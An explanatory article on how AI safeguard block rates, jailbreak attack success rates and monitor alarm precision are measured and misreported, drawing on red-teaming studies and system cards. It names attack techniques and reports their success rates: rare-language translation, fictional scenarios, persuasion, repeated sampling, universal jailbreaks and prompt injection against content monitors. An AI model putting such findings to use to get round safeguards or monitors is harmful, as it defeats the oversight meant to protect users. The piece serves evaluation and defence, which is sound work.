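# Reporting AI safeguard block and detection rates relative to attack volume

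## What a block rate measures and what it leaves out

A block rate is the share of attempts to misuse an AI system that a safeguard stops. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish block rates when they release a new model. Vendors of security filters and outside groups that test both models and filters also publish them. They usually report a single percentage, such as 95% of attacks blocked.

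Such a measure is called a safeguard. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that developers use to prevent people from eliciting harmful information or actions. Other safeguards protect the user from prompt injection, in which outsiders hide instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. In both cases, an attack is an effort to make the system do something its safeguards exist to prevent. One attack may take many attempts, each usually a single prompt or conversation.

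A block rate is the share of attempts that were blocked, so it doesn't show how many attempts there were. A service that faces fifty attempts a month and one that faces fifty million can both report a block rate of 95%.

### What each kind of safeguard counts

Developers train most chat models to decline harmful requests, and this trained refusal is the innermost safeguard. Testers measure it by sending harmful prompts to the bare model and counting the safe answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes such tests with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. OpenAI ran them without the classifiers it uses in production, so the scores cover only one of several layers. Scores also depend on what counts as safe. Astra scored 0.998 for safe responses to severe requests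 on OpenAI's biology prompts, but a safe response need not be an outright refusal.

A filter is a separate program that scans what goes into the model or what comes out, and stops the exchange when it finds something harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports an early test of filters on both inputs and outputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone blocked 14% of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, and with the filters on, the figure rose above 95%. Anthropic measured the effect on ordinary users with a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, where the refusal rate went up by 0.38%, which was not statistically significant. The block rate is a percentage of generated attacks and the refusal rate is a percentage of user conversations, and neither rate measures how often real users attack Claude.

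*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, which flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial run. Because that figure includes any attacks in the traffic, it is a rough upper limit on the share of harmless requests flagged, not a direct measure of it. Filters can also have several stages. In an intermediate version of the same system, a first stage that used little compute passed about 10% of traffic to a more accurate second stage, which decided whether to refuse. Treating that 10% as a refusal rate would greatly overstate how often the system refused requests.

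Account monitoring works on a longer timescale and counts accounts. OpenAI sends accounts that cross certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, who may restrict or ban them. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned. These figures don't give a detection rate, because Anthropic does not estimate how many abusive accounts it missed. The bans also cover breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions, which need not involve any attack. The appeals don't give an error rate either. A little over 10% succeeded, but most banned users never appealed, and those who did are hardly a random sample.

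Developers use these layers together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists model refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection as parts of one approach, so a percentage means little without knowing which layers were active. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, and attributes the improvement to training of the model itself. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, found that a safeguarded configuration of Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests SecureBio had marked for refusal. The two rates can't be meaningfully compared because the subject, prompts and layers all differ.

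### Four cells

Every request to a service is either an attack attempt or harmless, and the safeguard either flags it or lets it pass. Here is one day's traffic at a hypothetical service that receives 100,000 requests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack attempts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| All requests | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

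The rates come from dividing one cell by the right total:

- detection rate (also called recall, or the true positive rate) = 900 / 1,000 = 90%
- false positive rate = 990 / 99,000 = 1%
- precision = 900 / 1,890 = 47.6%
- base rate = 1,000 / 100,000 = 1%

The detection rate uses only the top row of the table, and the false positive rate uses only the second. Precision, the share of flagged requests that really are attacks, uses the first column and so combines both rows, which makes it depend on how common attacks are. If attacks are rare enough, a safeguard that catches nine attacks in ten and flags one harmless request in a hundred can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags.

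"Refusal rate" is especially ambiguous. If this safeguard refuses whatever it flags, its refusal rate is 90% over harmful requests, 1% over harmless ones and 1.89% over all traffic. Accuracy, the share of all requests handled correctly, is a worse measure because a filter that never flagged anything would score 99%, higher than this safeguard's 98.91%.

A safeguard's detection rate equals its block rate only when it stops everything it flags in time. A monitor that reviews the previous day's logs may have a high detection rate and a block rate of zero. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) scores monitors that watch an AI agent at work, and gives credit only if the first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment it carries out the harmful goal. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) applies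 a similar rule to fraud by faked voice or video, giving no credit to a system that recognises the fake after the victim has sent the money.

Ho and colleagues also warn against reporting their attack prevention rate alone, since a system could score well by intervening in every interaction. They pair it with the share of legitimate interactions that the system does not disrupt. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of adversarial prompts on national security subjects, matches each adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. Among the older models in its ranking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a lower risk score than OpenAI's o3 (12.96 against 16.01), but it refused 21.07% of the harmless prompts, compared with 7.42% for o3. The risk score is an average of how much harmful content the judges found in each answer, so a score of 12.96 does not mean that the model blocked 87% of attacks.

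### From a rate to a count

To get from a percentage to a number of incidents, multiply the attempts by the share that gets past the safeguard:

expected successes = attempts × (1 − block rate)

In one month, a hypothetical service blocks 99% of 1,000,000 attempts and lets 10,000 through, while another blocks 90% of 1,000 and lets 100 through. The first service has the better safeguard but a hundred times as many successful attempts. If the two swapped safeguards, the first would let 100,000 through and the second 10. Changing the safeguard therefore changes the count by a factor of ten, while the difference in volume changes it by a factor of a thousand.

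The formula works even when attempts are not independent, because averages still add up. Dependence matters a lot, however, when calculating the chance of at least one success. The formula also treats every unblocked attempt as a success, so the result is an upper estimate when some of those attempts fail for other reasons.

The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the unblocked share, so the unblocked share is the better figure to compare. OpenAI's cyber jailbreak figure rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, to 91.5% for Astra, which means the unblocked share fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of 4.8. If attempts of that kind also became 4.8 times as common, the number of successes would not change. Anthropic's filters cut the success rate on its synthetic prompts from 86% to 4.4%, nearly twentyfold. Raising a block rate from 99% to 99.9% removes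 nine in every ten successes for the same number of attempts.

### Which question needs which figure

People ask at least four different things of a block rate, and it answers only one of them unaided.

| Question | Figures needed |
|---|---|
| Which of two filters stops more of these attacks? | Block rate of each on the same attacks |
| How much harm gets through in a given period? | Block rate, attack volume, harm per success |
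| How many alarms will reviewers face, and how many will be real? | Detection rate, false positive rate, total traffic, base rate |
| Will the safeguard hold against a determined attacker? | Block rate against attacks of stated strength, number of attempts |

Attack volume is irrelevant when comparing two filters, because both face the same prompts and the one that stops more of them is better against those prompts. But most filters have an adjustable threshold, and lowering it catches both more attacks and more innocent users. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tuned their competing systems to refuse the same share, 0.1%, of a public collection of chatbot conversations before comparing them. Pramod and colleagues compare detection rates while holding the false positive rate below 10%. Without such a control, the result can be hard to interpret. SecureBio reported a refusal rate of 82.9%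 for Astra, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. An operator who minds false refusals could reasonably prefer the older configuration, and one pair of figures per model is not enough to tell how much of the gain came from a better safeguard and how much from a stricter setting.

Estimating residual harm requires the attack volume, as the invented services show, and some idea of how useful a success is to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions under two different jailbreaks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. A tally would count each jailbreak as one success, although the first leaves the attacker with a much less capable assistant than the second.

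By Bayes' rule, the base rate, which is the share of traffic that consists of attack attempts, affects how many false alerts reviewers must check for each true one. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested a detector that scored 0.879 at ranking attacked sessions above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 2% of sessions attacked, it raised about twelve false alerts for every true one. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none varied that share.

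A determined attacker poses a different problem because he can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Anthropic opened a filtered version of Claude to the public for a week in February 2025, and 339 people spent around 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people had by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. One such jailbreak is a tiny fraction of 300,000 interactions, but whoever has it can reuse it and pass it on. Cunningham and colleagues therefore report effort alongside their rates. Their testers found four jailbreaks that answered every target question on the older filters, after 27 hours each on average, and one on a newer design, after 100 hours.

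### Whether a detection rate describes the safeguard alone

Some evaluators would object that attack volume does not belong in a description of a safeguard. A detection rate is the probability that the safeguard flags a request, given that the request is an attack attempt, so it does not depend on the amount of harmless traffic or the number of attempts. If the attack row of the four-cell table is multiplied by ten, the safeguard flags 9,000 of 10,000 attempts, which is still 90%, but precision rises from 47.6% to 90.1%. On this view, the detection rate describes the safeguard itself, while precision depends on where it is deployed, so a developer is right to publish the detection rate and let each operator work out precision.

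A block rate doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks in the test set. This is useful because misuse is rare in real traffic, and a test set with realistic proportions would have to be enormous to include any attacks. Abbasi and colleagues rely on the same property when they measure a detector once and then calculate its precision at attack rates from 1% to 10%. Pramod and colleagues leave out the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall, because it shifts with the proportion of harmful cases.

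However, this argument assumes that the mix of attacks stays fixed. A detection rate is an average over the attempts the tester included, so a safeguard that stops nearly all crude attempts but few skilled ones will have a different rate for each mix of the two. The differences between kinds of attack can be extreme. In the tests by Pramod and colleagues, monitors that judged the content of messages did no better than chance on prompt injections (0.52 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1), while monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.99. A content monitor's overall score would therefore depend heavily on the share of injections in the test set. OpenAI similarly cautions that scores on its fixed set of jailbreak prompts do not represent performance on real traffic. Attacker models generated those prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models score low.

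The false positive rate has the same weakness, because it depends on the mix of harmless sessions. When Abbasi and colleagues kept the attack rate at 2% and changed only the proportion of harmless sessions that resembled attacks, precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117.

In practice, the volume and mix of attacks probably change together, which makes it hard to vary one while holding the other fixed. Attempts may multiply because a working jailbreak has spread on a forum or because somebody has automated one technique, and then most of the new attempts are of a single kind. A detection rate measured on the earlier mix could be far higher or far lower than the rate for these new attempts.

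## Defining an attempt, a goal and a success before counting

A block rate depends on what counts as an attempt and which attempts count as successes. Red teams, the people or programs that test a system by attacking it with permission, usually publish their results as an attack success rate (ASR). If each attempt counts once and everything the safeguard misses counts as a success, the ASR is 100% minus the block rate. But red teams often count in other ways, so the same test can produce very different percentages.

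Suppose a red team picks 100 harmful goals and makes ten attempts at each. Sixty of the 1,000 attempts succeed, achieving 24 of the goals.

| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed | 60 / 1,000 = 6% |
| Share of goals reached on the first attempt | 5 / 100 = 5% |
| Share of goals reached at least once in ten attempts | 24 / 100 = 24% |
| Share of attempts that succeed, if the team leaves a goal once it has reached it | 24 / 856 = 2.8% |

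In the last row, the first success on each of the 24 goals came at the fourth attempt on average, so there were 96 attempts on those goals and 760 on the other 76. Stopping early lowers the rate because it removes attempts at the goals that were easiest to reach. All four figures are attack success rates, and a reader who sees only "ASR: 24%" or "ASR: 2.8%" can't tell that they describe the same model under the same attack.

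### A threat model in three parts

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) is meaningful. They find the name misleading because ASRs usually measure the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that succeed.

The test starts from a threat model with three parts. The success criteria define which responses count as harmful for a given request. The goal distribution describes which harmful requests matter and how often each comes up. The conditions cover what the attacker has, such as time, information and access to the model's settings. In practice, a test needs stand-ins for the first two. A judge (a person, a list of phrases or another language model) decides whether each response meets the success criteria, and a fixed list of prompts represents the goals.

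Two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable if they meet two requirements. Conceptual coherence means that the quantities behind the ASRs would be worth comparing even if the testers had measured both perfectly. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this requirement, and recruiting more patients wouldn't help. Measurement validity means that the test measures the quantity its designers intended. A test fails this requirement when the judge misapplies the success criteria or the prompts misrepresent the goals.

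Prompts surprisingly often fail to match the goals they are meant to test. Chouldechova and colleagues reread 160 prompts that Junjie Chu and colleagues had written to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of those policies forbids. Of the ten prompts about political activities, one could not be answered without clearly violating OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Chu's team had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and contrasted them with OpenAI's explicit ban. A model could have reached much of that rate just by answering harmless questions.

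Comparisons between categories of harm have a similar problem, because test designers rarely match the prompts for difficulty. A model may do worse on adult content than on hate speech only because the adult prompts were milder.

### The best of 392 responses against one

The main example in Chouldechova and colleagues' paper compares two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues had reported an ASR of 89% for their own method, which varies a model's text-generation settings, and 31% for an older method that adds a computed string to the prompt. They concluded that theirs was more effective. But their method collected 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge, while the older method got one response per request.

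If a request succeeds on 1% of single tries, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is about 98%, so the extra tries alone could explain a very large gap. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that it would be fairer to give the older method 392 tries too, using the strings it generates as it runs.

They also reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, collecting 49 responses to each prompt at every setting. The share of single responses that succeeded stayed around 20%, except at the most random settings. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose steadily as the output became more random. More randomness reduced the chance of success on many prompts, but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and a slight chance per response becomes a much larger chance of at least one success in 49. Huang and colleagues had presented some settings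 as making the model more vulnerable, but most of the effect came from combining random settings with a generous way of counting.

Repeating an unaltered prompt is a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of Chu's 160 prompts unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with sampling set to be very random, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks Chu's team tried on that model scored 88%, also counting any success in about 50 tries. The judges were not identical, so the five-point difference means little, but most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%. Chu's team had compared the jailbreaks with a baseline of 31%, which gave each unaltered prompt only one try.

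### Attempts that rarely succeed and scenarios that usually break

Gray Swan, a company that organises public red-teaming contests, ran one with the AI Security Institute and ranked the models by total breaks divided by total chats. Llama 3.3 70B had 4,951 breaks in 76,228 chats, or 6.49%. Gray Swan cautioned that this overall rate is an incomplete measure of security. For example, it doesn't show whether the breaks covered every forbidden behaviour or only a few easy ones.

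Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) separates the two. Reflection AI commissioned the same company to attack Beam, an open-weight model, with an automated red team that made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. The ASR is the share of attempts that produced a harmful response, and the break rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did.

Attempts rarely succeeded for biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, influence operations, other harmful content and prompt injection. The attacker could break fewer than half of the scenarios for biological and chemical weapons, but most of the scenarios in the other four categories. The rates per attempt alone don't show that difference. The attacker also explores many dead ends on purpose, so its ASR partly reflects how it searches. An attacker that wasted more attempts would have a lower ASR even if Beam were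 no safer.

The definition of success also varies within the Beam report. In Reflection AI's own conversation tests, Beam refused 88.9% of harmful requests or steered them towards something safe. The other 11.1% counted as failures, even where Beam had only asked a clarifying question or had left out the harmful details. In the biology scenarios, an answer counted as a success for the attacker only if it scored at least 13 of 18 points for operational detail. The failure rate from the conversations and the attack success rate from the biology scenarios are therefore not comparable.

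An attack can also fail because the model is bad at completing tasks. Reflection AI's prompt injection tests count an attack as successful only when the agent completes the attacker's task. On one of these tests, Nemotron 3 Ultra had an attack success rate of 1.2%, lower than the 3.1% for Reflection AI's own model, Beam. But Nemotron completed only 60.8% of its ordinary tasks without an attack, compared with 87.6% for Beam, and Reflection AI notes that Nemotron's low attack success rate partly reflects its failure to act at all.

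### How much the judge and the budget can change

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with the same 50 harmful requests. They scored the results with three judges:

- A keyword judge counted a success whenever the response contained none of a list of refusal phrases.
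- A classifier, trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, gave each response a risk score.
- A larger language model, Qwen3-30B, applied a published rubric that asks whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

The table shows the share of the 150 combinations of request and model that each judge counted as successful, for three of the attacks individually and averaged over all eight.

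| Attack | Keyword judge | Classifier | Language model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first under the keyword judge and the classifier and last under the language model judge. When Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna responses that their scoring model had selected for this attack, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those responses count as successes under the keyword judge because they contain no refusal, but they don't help an attacker. The 96.0% is therefore a fair measure of how often the models failed to refuse, but it greatly overstates how often they helped.

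The language model judge found successes in more than a third of the fictional scenarios, where the classifier found none, so it is not simply stricter. Their disagreement alone doesn't show which is mistaken, because they may be using different definitions of success. Settling that would take human labels for individual responses, which Nguyen and colleagues did not collect systematically. They also did not validate Qwen3-30B as a judge, and they had used it inside some of the attacks, so it was partly judging attacks it had helped carry out.

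The number of tries also affected which attack scored higher. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% under the language model judge, and the fictional scenario scored 32%. Rewriting had used five separate searches of up to five revisions each, while the fictional scenario had produced one response. When Nguyen and colleagues cut rewriting to a single search and gave the fictional scenario five responses, so that each had at most five tries, rewriting fell to 16% and the fictional scenario rose to 66%.

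The reversal shows that a ranking of attacks can depend on a budget that a headline ASR leaves out. It doesn't show that the fictional scenario is the better attack. For rewriting, the change reduced both the number of responses and the number of starting points, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Nguyen and colleagues also ran each version only once and claim no statistical significance.

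In a further test, the researchers sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 unaltered. With one response per request, the success rate was zero according to all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% according to the keyword judge, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to the language model judge. One researcher read the responses informally and estimated about 42%. Repeated sampling therefore produced harmful answers that a single response per request had missed, but more than half of the keyword judge's successes were probably false positives.

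### Reporting the spread across configurations

Most attacks have adjustable parts, such as the template for the prompt or the number of rounds of conversation, and researchers tend to report the combination that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting the whole spread. Alongside the best ASR they would publish the mean over all tested configurations, and two further measures:

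variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

union coverage = share of prompts on which at least one configuration succeeded

A variant sensitivity of 0 means every configuration did equally well, and a value near 1 means the best one was an outlier. Maple and colleagues ran one attack in 36 configurations on 100 prompts. Against Mistral-7B, the best configuration succeeded on 81% of prompts and the mean was 15.94%, which gives a variant sensitivity of 0.803. Union coverage was 100%, meaning every prompt succeeded with at least one configuration. Llama-3.1-8B looked much safer, with a best ASR of 17% and a mean of 2.69%, but its union coverage was still 43%.

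A competent attacker is likely to use the best configuration, which is a reason to report it. Maple and colleagues agree that it is worth reporting, but point out that a competent attacker can also switch configurations when one fails. A defender who prepares only for the best configuration will miss prompts on which the others succeed.

The mean, however, depends on which configurations the researchers happened to try. Fifteen of the 36 never succeeded against Mistral-7B, and without them the mean would have been 27.3%. Union coverage allows 36 tries per prompt while the best ASR allows one, the same mismatch as in the comparison between 392 responses and one. Some of the gap between 81% and 100% may therefore come from the extra tries rather than from variety among the configurations. Drawing 36 responses from the best configuration alone would show how much. With that control added, publishing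 the full results for each configuration seems clearly better than publishing the maximum, and it takes little extra work because the researchers have already run the tests.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even after the unit, goals and budget are settled, the measured ASR depends on which responses the judge records as successes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier found 97.4% of the real successes, but 16.5% of the successes it recorded were false. When three general chat models acted as judges, 81% to 94% of the successes they recorded were real, but they found only 6% to 65% of the real successes. These judges would produce very different ASRs from the same responses.

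If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra can undo their average effect. Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it records as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it records as successes. Real successes make up a share α of all attempts and failures make up 1 − α, so

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

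Gathering the terms in α gives

measured ASR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

and therefore

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language models used as judges. The formula requires a judge that does better than chance, meaning its TPR is higher than its FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes.

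The correction matters most when successes are rare. In an invented test of 100,000 attempts, 0.1% actually succeed, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Recorded as success | Recorded as failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Failed attempts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All attempts | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The measured ASR is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and only 90 of the 1,089 recorded successes (about 8%) are real. A judge that most people would call accurate makes a safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts look like one that stops 98.9%. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001.

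The same judge underestimates the success rate when successes are common. If half of all attempts succeeded, it would measure 45.5%, because the successes it missed would outnumber its false alarms. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of about 9%, so a judge like this makes safeguards with lower true rates look worse than they are and those with higher rates look better.

Gao recommends reporting an ASR corrected for the judge's precision, the share of recorded successes that are real. But precision depends on how common real successes are. The hypothetical judge's precision is 8% here but would be 98.9% on a set where half the responses were successes, so its TPR and FPR are better figures to apply to other tests.

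#### Where the correction breaks down

Evaluators don't know the judge's exact error rates, so they estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of responses with human labels, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. In the invented test, an estimated FPR of 0.9% instead of 1% would give an estimated true success rate of 0.21%, double the correct figure. An estimated FPR of 1.1% would give an impossible rate, slightly below zero.

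Errors that small are hard to avoid. If the judge wrongly recorded ten successes among 1,000 failed responses in the calibration set, the 95% confidence interval for its FPR would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected success rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.7%, before allowing for uncertainty in the other figures. A weak judge makes the problem worse because the formula divides by TPR minus FPR. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), when that difference is small, the correction becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply.

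When successes are rare, it is usually better to have people read every response the judge recorded as a success. In the invented test, that means reading 1,089 responses to find the 90 real successes. Reading a random sample of the other 98,911 responses would be almost useless, since only ten of them are successes. To find out how many successes the judge misses, evaluators need a separate set of known successes.

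The error rates must also use the same unit as the ASR. Nguyen and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that wrongly records 1% of failed responses as successes. If an attacker gets 50 responses per goal and the errors are independent, this judge will record a false success on 39.5% of goals even when no response is harmful. The per-response FPR of 1% would therefore be far too low to use in correcting a per-goal ASR. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a similar problem with a judge for customer transactions. The judge found about a fifth of the known kinds of failure, but correcting the failure rate would have required the share of individual failed turns that it found. The paper therefore presents its corrected figures as rough illustrations.

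Judges also make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge makes more false alarms than misses on the first system and the reverse on the second, so it measures success rates of 60% and 46%. The same paper also cites a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked more vulnerable than Claude Haiku under a rule-based judge (40% against 24%) but less vulnerable under a judge based on ChatGPT (36% against 64%).

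*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' good results on ordinary harmful text did not carry over to the distorted text that attacks can produce. The judges' reliability also varied considerably between types of attack. Error rates measured on a single calibration set may therefore be wrong for every attack in a comparison, by a different amount for each.

For these reasons, the corrected rate should accompany the measured one, not replace it. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the boundaries of their assignment, is a good model. Its main results are a lower bound, which counts only the violations that a program could verify, and an uncorrected estimate, which adds the judge's findings. It gives the corrected rate as a sensitivity analysis.

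### What to fix before the first attempt

A red team should decide four things before it sees any results, because each can change the attack success rate (ASR) enough to turn a poor result into a good one.

A report should first choose a unit of counting that fits its question. An ASR per attempt suits a forecast of how many harmful responses will get past the safeguards, and an ASR per goal, with the number of attempts stated, suits a claim about a determined attacker. The report should also define "attempt", because its meaning varies between tests. In the Beam tests an attempt was one message from the attacker, and the 200 messages could be spread over several conversations, while the public contest counted whole chats.

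Somebody should check that answering each prompt in the goal set would break the relevant policy, and then freeze the list. The team also has to decide whether to weight every request or every category equally when averaging, because the results differ unless the categories are the same size.

A team choosing a judge should write down the success criteria and the threshold as well as the model's name. People should label a sample of responses from every combination of model and attack the team plans to compare. If one model helps the attacker search for promising prompts, a different model should do the final scoring, because the search can find prompts that score well with the first model without producing anything useful.

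The stopping rule sets the maximum number of attempts per goal and says what ends a run early. Unaltered prompts should get the same maximum so the baseline is fair. If the attacker stops at the first success, the ASR should be per goal, since the rate per attempt would fall for the reason given at the start, from 6% to 2.8% in the invented test. If a run ends when the judge detects a success, a false positive records a success that never happened and also cancels the remaining attempts, one of which might have succeeded.

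## Working out how many alarms are real

Attacks make up a large share of most test sets, but on a live service they may be one exchange in a thousand or one in a million. When the rate is closer to one in a million, even a safeguard with excellent test results can raise alarms that are nearly all false.

Most people's intuition about how many alarms are real is wrong. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of people with a disease and 99% of people without it. One person in 10,000 has the disease. In a city of a million, 100 people are ill and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Judging the result by the test's accuracy alone, without considering how rare the disease is,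 is called base-rate neglect or the base-rate fallacy.

### From Bayes' rule to precision

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends on the base rate b, the detection rate D and the false positive rate F. Among N exchanges, b × N are attack attempts, and the safeguard flags D × b × N of them. The remaining (1 − b) × N are harmless, and it flags F × (1 − b) × N of those. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms cancels N:

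precision = (D × b) / (D × b + F × (1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an alarm given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alarm.

A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are attack attempts. Its detector catches 99% of the attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.05%, about the share of production traffic that Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged.

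- true alarms = 0.99 × 100 = 99
- false alarms = 0.0005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 5,000
- precision = 99 / 5,099 ≈ 1.9%

If a tester changed only the base rate and ran the same detector on 10,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless prompts, it would raise 9,900 true alarms and five false ones, a precision of 99.95%.

| Attack attempts in traffic | False alarms per true alarm | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.0005 | 99.95% |
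| 1 in 100 | 0.05 | 95.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 66.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 16.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 51 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 505 | 0.2% |

The same rule is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds that an alarm is real = (D / F) × odds of an attack before the alarm

Here D / F is 1,980, so an alarm is strong evidence. It raises the chance that an exchange is an attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 52. The odds form also shows that for half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate. Improving the detection rate would hardly raise precision. If this detector caught every attack, it would raise one more true alarm a day, and its precision would still be below 2%. Halving the false positive rate would nearly double precision, to 3.8%.

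### The false positive rate Axelsson asked for

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) had already applied this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The 2000 version uses the example of a small installation with a few dozen users, whose machines write a million log records a day. Axelsson assumed two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 belonged to an intrusion.

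With a perfect detection rate and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of the alarms would be real. A more realistic detection rate of 70% would lower that share to 58%. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms would be real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that point. He concluded that such an installation needed a false positive rate below 1 in 100,000, and that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do.

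He considered a detector tolerable if at most half of its alarms were false. He had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that 50% was generous, and that most operators would already distrust a device with that many false alarms. He then compared published test results with his target. Most detectors that flag unusual activity had false positive rates at least ten times too high. Some others, including the best of those that look for known attack patterns, came close to meeting it.

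The figure of 1 in 100,000 applies to that imaginary installation, and Axelsson acknowledged guessing the number of intrusions. A service that is attacked more often could accept a higher false alarm rate. His more general advice, which holds for any base rate, was to judge the false alarm rate against the number of intrusions one expects to detect.

He also pointed out that the result depends on the unit of analysis. For a chatbot, the false positive rate and the base rate must both be measured per exchange or both per conversation. A filter that wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges would flag about 0.5% of harmless ten-exchange conversations, if its errors were independent.

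### A cheap filter followed by a costlier one

A large language model usually judges a doubtful request better than a small filter does, but running one over all traffic is expensive. Many operators therefore run a cheap filter first and pass what it flags to a more expensive one.

Suppose the invented service adds a second stage that confirms 95% of the real attacks it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless exchanges. This stage checks only the 5,099 exchanges that the first filter flagged, about 0.05% of the traffic. It confirms 94 of the 99 real attacks and 50 of the 5,000 false alarms, so precision rises from 1.9% to 65%. The detection rate falls from 99% to 94% because both stages have to catch an attack.

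The second stage does so well because the first stage raises the base rate of attacks from 1 in 100,000 in the original traffic to about 1 in 52 in the traffic that reaches the second stage.

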